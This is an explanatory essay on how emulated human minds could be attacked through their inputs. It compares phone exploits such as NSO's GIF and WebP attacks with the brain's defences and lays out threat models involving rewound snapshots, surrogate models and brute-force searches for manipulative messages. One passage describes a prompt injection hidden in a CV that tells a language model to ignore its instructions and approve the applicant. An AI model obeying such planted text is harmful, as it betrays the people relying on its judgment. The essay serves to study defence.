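# Protecting emulated human minds from adversarial inputs

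## Emulated minds and attacks through their inputs

An emulated mind is a human mind that runs as a program on a computer. The program reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think, remember and act as that person would. Researchers call the technique whole brain emulation, and its popular name is uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain.

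An emulated person would receive every sight, sound and word through a computer, quite possibly one that somebody else owns. This would expose them to adversarial inputs, which someone chooses to make a mind or program behave, believe or feel in ways that serve the chooser and go against the target's interests. Engineers can use methods such as memory protection and input checking to keep untrusted data away from the inner workings of ordinary software, but a brain has no obvious counterpart to these defenses. Whether anyone could still protect an emulated mind is an open question. The evidence is indirect and comes from arguments, experiments on living brains, harm that people already suffer, and designs that exist only on paper.

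The idea is familiar from fiction. In David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), an image kills whoever looks at it. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), a pattern of visual noise in a virtual world wrecks the minds of programmers who see it. "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about one man's scanned brain, which strangers copy and put to work, and it describes how they keep the copies cooperative. These stories aren't evidence that such attacks would work, because their writers made up the effects.

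### From a brain to a running program

Later writers build on *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. For the scan, technicians would chemically fix a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice, destroying the brain in the process. Most experts at the workshop behind the paper thought the images would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. In the translation step, software traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) and estimates how each synapse behaves. This produces a database of parts and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. The computer then simulates the brain by applying those rules repeatedly.

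An emulated mind also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom point to evidence that people cut off from sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, so a defender cannot switch off all input. But the surroundings do not have to connect to the outside world. Paul Christiano's proposed "secure home" relies on this, placing the mind in a private virtual environment under the same encryption as the mind itself.

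A simulation matches a mind's outward behaviour, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would have the memory or report not having it. Learning how to trick the diary model would therefore tell us rather little about how to trick the diarist.

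Sandberg and Bostrom also stress that the builders need not understand what the circuits do, as long as they get the parts and the rules right. This makes an emulation easier to build but is a problem for anyone trying to defend one, because the operators could have a complete working copy of a person without knowing which synapses encode her trust in her sister.

In *Everything and More* (2022), Mandelbaum doubts that copying a brain's wiring diagram would produce a mind. He argues that beliefs may depend only on the role a state plays, but that this is much less clear for experiences and motives, and that brain chemistry may matter as well as wiring. If he is right about experience, an attack on an emulation might not make anyone suffer, but it could still hijack the emulation's behaviour.

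If emulation works, the person's entire state becomes data that is stored somewhere. The host is the computer that runs the emulated mind, together with whoever controls that computer. A snapshot is a saved copy of the mind's complete state at one moment. Rewinding means restarting the mind from an earlier snapshot, so that it forgets what happened since. An attacker could use rewinding to try one message after another on a person who never remembers the previous attempt.

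### What exists in 2026

Human emulation is a long way off. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped pieces of mouse and human brain were each about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells in the human piece. Nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most models also left out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that shifts mood, learning and perception, which is a serious omission if the concern is manipulation.

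Work on the fruit fly has advanced fastest. On 3 September 2026, Google and the research centre HHMI Janelia published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map so far. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations of it to video games.

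Earlier in the year, the startup Eon Systems had claimed to have built the first emulation of a whole fly brain that drives a simulated body and produces several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, which links the model to the body.

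Mineault (2026) examined several demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies." A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu's team therefore gave every neuron identical parameters and multiplied all the connection counts by one constant, which they found by trial and error. Impressively, stimulating the sugar-sensing cells still produces simple feeding behaviour. The simulation's connections cannot change with experience, however, so inputs can provoke the simulated fly but cannot persuade it of anything or leave it with a bad memory.

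Tests of attacks on these models can also mislead. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The resulting model walked like a real fly, but they call it biologically meaningless and built it to make that point. If a hostile stimulus had made it stumble, the trained network alone might have been the cause.

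A team has run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*). The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general, not any individual mouse.

Forecasts for mapping a whole mouse brain differ considerably. Researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to cheaper imaging and automated tracing. It also predicts that a human brain will likely run on a computer within the next few decades. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which would require beating both mapping estimates. A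 map may also not be enough to emulate a brain. Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, notes that scientists have long had the worm's complete wiring diagram and still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer.

### One message, from the network to the neurons

A stranger might send an emulated woman a picture and a few lines of text. Sandberg and Bostrom's design has a brain emulator, a body simulator and an environment simulator, surrounded by management software that handles backups, firewalls, error detection and encryption. The message would have to pass through most of this system before she saw it.

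A message to an emulated woman first travels over the network as ordinary data. Anyone along the way can delay or block it, and can alter it if nothing protects it. The host that receives it can read, replace or discard it. The host also stores the woman herself as data, so a dishonest host can do much worse than tamper with her messages.

Next the environment simulator turns the file into something in her world, perhaps a sheet of paper on a desk. Sandberg and Bostrom regard this as the most convenient place to bring in outside information. Messages are probably also easiest to block here, because each is still a separate object that conventional software can scan, crop or delete.

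When she looks at the paper, the system must work out what light would reach her eyes and convert it into nerve signals. This step is called sensory encoding, and crude versions already exist. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes Eon's fly as converting events such as touching food or getting dust on the antennae into electric currents in particular sensory neurons, in a cycle that repeats every 15 milliseconds. For vision, a second model predicts which cells a scene would activate, and the system injects that activity into the connectome. The hobbyist who connected the male fly map to the game *Doom* also turned brightness and colour into signals for visual neurons he chose.

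In both cases a person decided which neurons receive which inputs. Somebody would have to make the same kind of decisions for a human emulation, and could use them to protect it, for instance by capping how fast a scene may flicker. But an encoder is software too, and a corrupted one could deliver patterns that no real eye would produce.

Finally, the signals spread through the simulated neurons. As the woman reads the letter and thinks about it, some of her synapses change. Burning the virtual letter would not undo these changes, which are small, scattered, and mixed in with the changes from everything else she did that day. Rewinding her would remove them, but it would also erase the rest of her day.

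### Sensory, symbolic and direct attacks

An attacker can target different points along this path, and it helps to ask what you would have to change to make the attack fail.

Sensory input does damage through its physical form, while symbolic input does damage through its meaning. A flashing pattern that sets off a seizure would work just as well on someone who cannot read, and dimming or slowing it could make it harmless. A threat, a forged letter from a relative or a clever but unsound argument keeps most of its force when it is read aloud or set in a different typeface, and often when it is translated, so limits on brightness or volume will not stop it.

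A direct write changes the stored state of a brain or emulation without passing through its senses. This takes electrodes, drugs or surgery on a living person, but on an emulated person it takes permission to modify a file. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that simulation software provides interfaces for reading out the state of the system and feeding in stimuli, so the access points would exist for legitimate reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulated drugs and simulated brain stimulation as possible uses. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, which suggests that even a small write can matter, though it is hard to know which neuron to choose.

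Real attacks could mix these categories. A picture file might contain malformed data that exploits a bug in the environment simulator and gives the attacker control of the host. The attacker could then edit the woman's memory without her ever having seen the picture. This is a direct write, even though it began with a file sent to her, and the remedy is better conventional security because the flaw was in the simulator, not her brain.

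### When influence becomes compromise

Other people change our minds all the time, and mostly we are glad of it. A definition that treated every outside influence as an attack would include friendship and school. We also can't check a person's behaviour against a specification, as we can with a program, because people don't have one.

A workable substitute is to count a mind as compromised when an adversarial input has changed the person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour and they would reject the change if they understood how it came about.

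A friend might use a good argument to talk the emulated woman out of a bad investment by showing her the company's accounts. Even if she learns everything about how this persuaded her, including that the friend planned the conversation for a week and picked the most alarming page, the accounts still show a loss, so she has no reason to change her mind back.

An advertisement is a less clear case. She may have learned from it that a product exists and what it costs, which she can happily endorse. She may also have heard the same tune hundreds of times until the brand felt trustworthy, and she might lose that feeling if someone explained where it came from. But plenty of people know how advertising works, buy the product anyway and don't feel wronged. The answer depends on the advertisement and the customer, and I see no way to draw a sharp line.

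The seizure-inducing image is easier to judge. It gives her no reasons, and fully understanding how it works would not make her want the seizure. Consent can still change the judgment. A patient who agrees to watch flashing lights in a clinic so that a doctor can diagnose epilepsy has endorsed the procedure, including the risk of a seizure.

A victim's testimony is useless for detecting an edited memory. Suppose the host alters an emulated woman's memory so that she recalls signing a contract she never saw. She will sincerely defend that memory because nothing in her experience marks it as foreign, and she can give an informed answer only if someone shows her the record of the edit. Even that record does not prove an attack, since she might have requested an edit herself, for example to dull the memory of an assault. Linssen and Koene also warn that mistakes in reconstructing a brain's connections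 could erase or distort memories. Such a mistake could leave her in the same state as a malicious edit, so telling the two apart requires the history of the change as well as its result.

An attacker could also target her judgement itself. An edit that makes her devoted to the host could make her pleased about the edit too, so she would pass the endorsement test. The test therefore has to rely on her judgement from before the change. This is only a thought experiment for a biological human, but somebody could restart an old snapshot of an emulated one, explain what happened and ask whether she endorses the edit.

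The explanation given to the earlier self is itself an input, and it may come from a party that badly wants a particular answer. The earlier self may also reject a change for the wrong reasons. For example, a devout twenty-year-old might object on hearing that she will lose her faith at forty after decades of honest reading. She is supposed to judge how the change came about, but she will find it hard to ignore the result.

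## How software isolates untrusted input, and what a brain does instead

In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone. It arrived as a message attachment with a name ending in .gif, the usual ending for short looping animations. Nobody had to tap on it, because the phone processed the file automatically, and that was enough to let the attacker run commands on the phone. The file came from NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, took it apart and ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. (An exploit is an attack that takes advantage of a flaw in a program.)

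Phones defend against hostile files by checking the format of incoming data, giving each program its own memory, keeping data apart from instructions, and limiting what each program may do. NSO's file got past all of these defences.

### Checking the format

A careful program checks a file's structure before acting on its contents, and rejects anything malformed. The iPhone's vulnerability arose because Apple wanted GIFs to loop forever. Before showing a message, the phone called a function that, judging by its name, should only have copied the file. The function instead decoded the picture and drew it again, using software that ignored the .gif extension and worked out the format from the contents. This let NSO send a PDF labeled as a GIF, and gave attackers access to the decoders for more than 20 image formats, which probably contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

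Checks can also come too late. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) describes a 2023 attack that hid a WebP image inside a pass for Apple's Wallet app. A WebP file contains tables that tell the decoder how to decompress the picture. The decoder built these tables in memory and checked them for errors a few lines of code later. An invalid table could take up more room than the decoder had reserved and overwrite the memory after it before the decoder detected the error and stopped.

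Eyes and ears restrict the format of what reaches a brain, since they respond only to certain wavelengths and frequencies. Beyond that, a brain works rather like the WebP decoder, in that it has to process an input to find out what the input is. Someone can stop reading a cruel letter, for example, but only after reading enough to know that it is cruel. The processing also leaves traces. The synapses that change as she reads the letter will help to process whatever she reads later. No known part of the brain can inspect an input in full without being affected by it.

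### Separate memory

An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory. When a process refers to a location in memory, the processor looks it up in that process's table, which only the operating system can edit. A banking app's memory does not appear in a photo viewer's table, so the photo viewer ordinarily cannot read or change it.

This protects processes from each other but not from their own bugs. NSO's PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s for scanned documents. To draw it, the decoder first added up how many symbols it would need, using a counter that could not go above about 4.3 billion. The file pushed the total past this limit, and the counter wrapped round to a small number, like the odometer of an old car. The decoder therefore reserved too little memory, wrote past the end of it, and overwrote the record of the page's height. The page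 now appeared enormous, so later drawing commands could reach memory far outside its real bounds. All of this memory belonged to the process, so the table did not block access to it.

A brain resembles one large process. Its regions specialise, and damage to the visual areas can leave speech intact, but this isn't access control. A woman uses largely the same neurons to read a letter from her bank and a letter from a swindler, and a synapse that helps store one memory can help store others. Brain chemistry regulates how easily synapses change, which is one reason people remember frightening events so well. An attacker can exploit this by frightening the target.

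### Data and instructions

Processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything in it as a program. Databases need a similar separation. Suppose a website asks for your name and pastes your answer into a command to its database. If you type a command instead of a name, you may be able to read or change everything in the database. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately so that the database never treats the name as a command. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that websites now rarely have this flaw.

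NSO got around the separation without breaking it, since the processor still ran only Apple's software. A JBIG2 image is a series of drawing commands, some of which combine bits using logical operations such as AND and XOR. Anyone who can apply these operations anywhere in memory can, in principle, compute anything. NSO's file used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small working computer inside the image decoder, including circuits for adding and comparing numbers, and ran the next stage of the attack on it.

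For a person, words can be information and instruction at once. David C makes a similar point about large language models, which process a prompt as one stream of text with no built-in boundary between data and instructions. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. A human recruiter would probably reject the applicant for this, so people are better at noticing when an order comes from someone with no right to give it. But deleting every order from a letter would not make it safe for a human to read. "Your son is in hospital" contains no instruction, yet it would make his mother rush to the hospital whether or not it was true.

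### Limited privileges

Engineers expect some attacks to succeed, so they also restrict what a program can do if an attacker takes control of it. A process that decodes pictures doesn't need the microphone or the address book, and the operating system can deny it both. Engineers call this restricted environment a sandbox, and NSO's improvised computer was running inside one.

Beer and Groß (2022) explain how the captured process escaped. It could still send messages to CommCenter, which handles telephone services. One type of message could carry almost any kind of object, including a small formula for the recipient to evaluate. Apple had foreseen some of the danger, so a newly arrived formula stayed disabled until the receiving code approved it. But one of Apple's internal toolkits contained an object whose loading code approved and evaluated any formula inside it without examining the formula.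 CommCenter had not loaded that toolkit, so the attackers also sent a text-to-speech voice, which caused the toolkit to load. The escape corrupted no memory. Apple later restricted what such formulas could do, but attackers used them again in an escape that Beer (2023) analysed, this time from the Safari browser's sandbox, which Apple had spent years hardening.

A brain has a few restrictions of this kind. For example, a person can't stop her kidneys because a letter tells her to. But her beliefs can influence almost everything she does on purpose, so someone who convinces her of the right falsehood can get her to sign a contract or hand over a password. David C passes on a simple rule that a language model handling someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A host could apply this rule to an emulated woman by preventing her from signing anything for a day after she reads a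 stranger's letter. That would protect her savings for the day, but she would still believe the letter afterward.

### How far the comparison goes

Each of these defences depends on a boundary that engineers built or at least wrote down, such as a table of permitted memory or the specification of a file format. Nobody has found equivalent boundaries in a brain, so nobody can protect a mind simply by applying existing computer defences. This is a narrower claim than saying that a brain is badly secured software.

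We cannot tell from this comparison how easy a mind would be to attack. A missing defence only helps an attacker who has an input that can exploit it. The iPhone had all four protections and was still compromised by a single file, and people have always lived among liars without any of these protections in the engineer's sense.

NSO also benefited from the huge number of phones that run identical software, an advantage that someone attacking a brain would lack. Even so, Beer found that the memory layout the 2023 attack relied on seemed to work on only a small range of iOS versions. Two people's brains surely differ more than two versions of iOS do, so an input tuned to one brain might do nothing to the other. This protection would disappear if an attacker obtained an exact copy of the emulated mind being targeted.

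### The protections a brain does have

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception relies on specialised systems that cannot consult most of what a person knows. He called this informational encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. The line with the tails looks longer, even after you have measured both.

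Encapsulation helps a defender because a liar cannot change what you see just by changing what you believe. The drawback is that if an attacker finds an image that fools your visual system, an explanation may correct your belief about the image but will not correct how it looks. Encapsulation also doesn't stop a false perception from producing a false belief.

Psychologists still disagree about how complete the encapsulation is. Some experiments seemed to show that people wearing heavy backpacks see hills as steeper. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed such evidence in 2016 and argued that the participants had probably guessed what the experimenters wanted to hear, since the effect went away when they were given an unrelated reason for the backpack. Critics objected that Firestone and Scholl had set aside the effects of attention, which may be the main way beliefs influence perception.

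Paul Churchland pointed out in 1988 that people who wear glasses that turn the world upside down gradually adapt to them. Long experience can therefore change perception, even if a belief cannot change it immediately. This older objection matters more for emulated minds because a host might control everything an emulated person sees for years.

Attention also offers some protection, because people are unlikely to be persuaded by a message they don't notice. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. But loud, bright or alarming things attract attention, and an attacker can easily make them.

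*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes a set of mental mechanisms that people use to avoid misinformation, including lies. Some assess whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Others assess the claim by checking how well it fits with what the listener already believes. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who are kind and have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

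The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested whether people check a claim before or after they accept it. They showed participants made-up facts about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the FALSE signal tended to remember the statement as true. This suggests that the mind stores a claim first and checks it afterwards, the same order that made the WebP decoder vulnerable.

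Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. I think the reply succeeds, but it doesn't explain what happens to the many claims a person doesn't care about when she hears them.

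Even on this more favourable account, the brain has no separate checker. According to Sperber and colleagues, a listener has to interpret a statement as if she were going to accept it, and she checks it against the same background beliefs that come to mind while she works out its meaning. These are a tiny sample of what she knows, and the speaker can influence which ones come to mind. In one of their examples, Barbara thinks Steve has a new girlfriend but expects Andy to doubt it, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot and leaves Andy to draw the conclusion. Barbara is sincere, but a con artist could use the same method.

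Researchers still disagree about how well vigilance works overall. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviews evidence from psychology and social science and concludes that people are not strongly gullible. In *Gaming epistemic vigilance*, Szegofi (2026) describes two schools of thought about misinformation, one that considers people too gullible or lazy to resist it and another that considers them vigilant. Experiments that directly measure persuasion bear on this disagreement, but few involve an attacker with a host's powers.

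Listeners are also protected because the risk of being caught deters speakers from lying. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that this vigilance is a large part of why speakers are honest. A liar may be caught and lose the listener's trust. A host that can rewind an emulated person avoids this risk, because it can restore her to a state from before she caught the lie.

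### Isolation around a mind and isolation within it

An emulated mind would be software, but software defences would protect it only at the boundary between the emulation and whatever is outside it. A host could run the emulation in its own memory, accept messages only in a few simple formats, and give other programs no permission to touch it. A malicious program on the same computer would then have to break through these barriers before it could edit the emulated person's memories.

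Isolation around the mind is a valuable defence against theft. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulated people, expects most of them to fear that someone will steal a copy of their mind and torture or enslave it. Isolation does not help with a letter that the host delivers and the woman reads, because the letter enters by the permitted route.

To protect her from the letter, the host would need isolation within the mind. It could try to copy memory protection by making her synapses read-only. Locking all of them would let her read the letter without lasting harm, but she would form no lasting memory of it or of anything else. To lock only some, the host would have to know which neural changes are legitimate learning and which are damage.

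Better neuroscience would only partly solve this. Suppose the woman receives a letter saying that her brother has died. A genuine letter and a perfect forgery would change her synapses in the same way, so examining her brain could not reveal whether the letter was true. An internal monitor might still catch cruder attacks, such as an induced seizure or an edit that no ordinary experience could have produced.

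In his forecast, Hanson assumes that complex brains will still be poorly understood when emulation arrives, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. This assumption could be wrong, because researchers could record every neuron of an emulation and repeat an experiment as often as they liked, which nobody can do with a living brain.

If the premise holds, the host could not build walls inside the mind, and an attacker could not write a chosen belief directly into it. But the attacker seems to have the advantage. He can try changes at random and keep whatever works without understanding why, whereas the defender has to prevent harmful changes that she may not be able to recognise. Hanson's own scenario eventually includes about a thousand useful tweaks, some of which might help make a worker obedient.

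A related worry is that brains are robust only against the kinds of trouble that animals have had to survive. People cope with fevers, ageing and the loss of many neurons, but no animal has faced an opponent who could adjust one chemical signal in one region of its brain, or show it ten thousand versions of the same scene. Mercier, who thinks well of human vigilance, concedes that it may lag behind new challenges. Still, people have adapted to many things evolution did not prepare them for, including writing, telephones and television advertising. None of those involved direct access to the brain, so they are better evidence about how people would handle hostile messages than about how they would handle hostile changes to their brains.

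## Threat models: what an attacker can see, control and repeat

Security engineers plan defences around a threat model, which describes what an attacker can see, what he can do and how many times he can try. The number of tries matters a great deal for an emulated mind, because an attacker who holds a copy can restart it from before a failed attempt and try again. A swindler who phones a biological woman and fails cannot undo the call, and he has made her more suspicious.

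Suppose someone wants the password to an emulated woman's savings. The weakest attacker can send her one message, and the strongest controls the computer that runs her emulation.

### Messages and conversations

An attacker who can send only one message has little advantage over someone who writes to a biological person. But if the emulated person has copies, the message may work on all of them. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who proposed the secure home, points out that if a clever argument could corrupt him, showing it to ten copies of him would produce ten corrupted copies. Hanson expects employers to train one emulated worker and copy her a million times, and most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 original people. In that economy, a message that fooled one worker might fool many others, at least until their separate experiences made them different.

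An attacker who can hold a long conversation with a target can adapt to her answers, as con artists and cult recruiters already do. The target has some protection, because she remembers what he said last week and can ask her sister about it.

Emulation could make this attacker faster. If he were also an emulation, running 1,000 times as fast as she did, he would have almost 17 minutes to think during each second of her time, and could research a reply while she drew breath. A biological person would be at the same disadvantage, though, and an emulated woman could at least speed herself up if she could afford the hardware.

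### Practising on a model of the person

A more patient attacker could practise before he contacts her. He would collect a record of what she has seen and heard and how she responded, then train a machine learning system on it to predict her responses. He can test as many letters as he likes on this system, which is called a surrogate model.

Most people leave a partial record of this kind in their emails and posts. An emulated person could leave a far better one, because everything she perceives reaches her through a computer that could log it. Hanson expects emulated people to save audio and video recordings of their lives, so she may compile much of the record herself.

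The attacker might try 10,000 letters on the model and send her only the best one. She never sees the failures, so they don't put her on guard. Preventing people from copying her would not stop him, since he needs only the model.

The attacker depends on his model of the emulated person being right. If he picks the highest-scoring letter out of 10,000, he will often pick one that the model has overrated. The model would also be least reliable about inputs unlike anything in her past. It might predict quite well which plea for money would move her, but be useless for finding a bizarre image that stuns her. Neuroscientists have had some success computing stimuli from models of real brains, but they could record how those brains responded, which an attacker with only her letters could not do.

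### Practising on the person

An attacker who has a snapshot of an emulated person does not need an accurate model of her, because he can test inputs on the snapshot itself. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano considers an emulated person whose encryption works perfectly, so that an attacker can neither read her mind nor edit it. On an ordinary computer, the attacker could still save a snapshot of her and try a billion inputs, restarting from the snapshot each time, until she responded the way he wanted. Later proposals try to prevent this kind of rewinding.

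If a story has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a password out of someone, a swindler with one phone call will almost certainly fail. With a billion tries at the same odds, he can expect about 1,000 successes, even if he doesn't understand why any of them worked.

He can also build on partial successes. In one conversation she might mention the nickname her late father used for her. The attacker rewinds her and opens the next conversation with the nickname. She has no memory of telling him, so it looks like proof that he knew her father. Christiano warns that an attacker needs to find only one situation where she lets her guard down, and that she may have revealed things she no longer remembers revealing.

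Christiano also worries that someone could persuade an emulated person to hand over her own source code, which would let the attacker run her without any of her protections. An attacker could also send trillions of malicious inputs to her home's software in the hope of triggering a bug.

Rewinding would also let the attacker change one word in a letter and show both versions to the same woman in exactly the same state of mind. A living participant has always read the first version by the time they read the second.

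Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes similar methods as a way to produce workers an organisation can trust. Operators would find out where the loyalties of a saved emulation's copies lay by putting them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing the emulation software directly. To improve training, they could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Shulman suggests that such experiments could also make the copies more willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

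Shulman has willing participants in mind, but the procedure would work the same way on unwilling ones. An attacker could select for obedience or gullibility instead of skill. Shulman's operators would also save each worker when she is most productive, rested and alert. An attacker would probably prefer a snapshot taken when she is vulnerable, such as the night after a funeral, and could start every attempt from that snapshot.

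Resetting can also help a defender. Shulman would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, so that its values have no time to drift. A copy corrupted by a visitor in the morning might be gone by the afternoon. But the fresh copy wouldn't recognise the visitor, who could come back with the same trick, so somebody else would have to keep a record of what the copies had heard. Shulman's proposal for copies who inspect a rival country would make such a record easier to keep, since he would keep their messages short and public.

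Snapshots can also go out of date. This doesn't matter to a thief who wants a password, because the copy knows it too. It matters more if he needs the original to do something, such as vote a certain way at next week's board meeting. By then she will have had a week of experiences that the snapshot lacks, and the speech that persuaded the copy may not persuade her. But Hanson estimates that emulated people could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so a thief who broke into the archive could find a snapshot only minutes old.

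Hanson also expects emulated people to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and so to suspect a test whenever something odd happens. This suspicion might make these attacks harder by leading people to refuse any strange request, so an attacker would do best to make his requests seem ordinary.

### Controlling the host

Whoever controls the host can do all of this and also change the woman's surroundings, body and mind. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase, change or secretly copy an emulated person. He also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who attribute "godlike powers" to someone who runs a simulated world, including the power to adjust an inhabitant's psychology and return to an earlier save point.

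A kidnapper has a little of the power over a biological captive that an attacker can have over an emulated mind. He can threaten her, keep her awake and lie about the outside world. But he can't show her a perfect forgery of her daughter, pause her for a year and tell her only a moment has passed, or make her forget that she refused him yesterday.

A host with write access to an emulation may still have reason to persuade her. If brains are still as poorly understood as Hanson assumes, the host won't know which changes would make her trust him. A convincing speech produces those changes without anyone having to locate them, because her own brain stores what she hears.

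Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another when she lacks something she needs to flourish, only the other person can supply it, and he is free to withhold it. By this standard an emulated adult resembles a very small child, except that she has an adult's mind and may stay dependent for her whole existence. Chomanski notes that each additional independent supplier makes her less vulnerable, and he prefers competing institutions to a single central one.

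Competition between hosts would probably protect an emulated person from high prices and neglect, because she could move to another host. It would protect her less from a host who wants to manipulate her, because he could keep a copy of her when she left, and neither she nor her new host could tell.

### Three kinds of weakness

An attacker with access still needs a weakness to exploit. In his work on AI systems that learn from human judgment, Christiano discusses three kinds of weakness. He considers a person who answers questions through a text channel, and he counts a series of messages as an attack if it makes the person stop cooperating honestly with whoever is on the other end.

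One possible attack is a magic phrase that makes a person's judgment fail. Christiano imagines someone who fails this way whenever he encounters the words "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of them. If the letters appeared one at a time, he might guess the phrase at "not playing so" and fail before seeing the rest. Nobody has found a phrase that does this to people. If one existed, an attacker could hardly find it by gradual improvement, because every wrong phrase would have no effect. A surrogate model of the emulated person wouldn't help unless the phrase had already come up in her life.

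The holder of a snapshot could try every possible three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion of them. If each takes a second to read, 1,000 copies of the woman, running at 1,000 times human speed, would get through them all in about three months. Trying every four-word phrase would take about 5,000 years.

Another weakness is susceptibility to unreasonably compelling arguments, which convince people without giving them good grounds for the conclusion. Christiano's test for such arguments is much like the endorsement test for compromise, applied to the process that convinced you. An attacker can work towards such an argument gradually by seeing which points the emulated person accepts and which make her frown. This method suits a long conversation, but works even better with a surrogate model.

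The remaining kind is an appeal to a broken intuition. People answer some questions immediately, without being able to explain the answer or break it into steps, and a few of those answers may be badly unreliable. In Christiano's example, someone panics while considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture, and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could arrange a discussion so that the conclusion depends on that one answer. The attacker would need to know which of the person's intuitions are broken, and staged situations like Shulman's would be a good way to find out.

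### How many tries would it take?

Christiano also proposes a measure of how hard an attack is to find. Imagine that he picks a question, or query, at random. He first chooses one of many strategies, none of them malicious, such as typing random characters or asking about an event in his own life, and then follows it. Write µ(Q) for the chance that this procedure produces a particular query Q. The complexity of the query is then

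k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance of drawing the query. A query that comes up once in 10^8 draws has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10^30 has about 100 bits. Christiano does not think this can be the right definition and expects somebody to find a better one.

An attacker can use any query that works. If a million queries would work, and a random draw has a 10^−30 chance of producing each one, the draw has a 10^−24 chance of producing a query that works. The difficulty of a random search therefore depends on the combined probability of all successful queries.

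Christiano feels fairly safe guessing that 10^8 random queries would contain no attack on a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who knows about all the dangers anyone could think of. He feels unsafe about numbers like 10^30 and isn't sure where in between attacks would begin to appear.

An emulated mind would make some of these searches quick. Christiano allows 30 seconds to write a query. Suppose the emulated person also needs 30 seconds to read and answer it, and never sleeps. One copy running at human speed would then take 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years, to answer 10^8 queries. If 1,000 copies share the work and each runs at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for emulated workers, they finish in about 50 minutes.

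| Random queries | One person at human speed | 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 95 years | 50 minutes |
| 10^12 | 950,000 years | about 1 year |
| 10^30 | about 10^24 years | about 10^18 years |

The last figure is about 70 million times the age of the universe, so a blind search through 10^30 queries is hopeless. But 10^12 queries fall within the range Christiano is unsure about, and a determined attacker could try them all in a year.

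Attackers wouldn't choose queries at random, though. Christiano suspects that even a little effort to choose promising queries would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A 1,000-fold speedup would cut the 50-minute search to 3 seconds, but the search through 10^30 queries would still take about 10^15 years.

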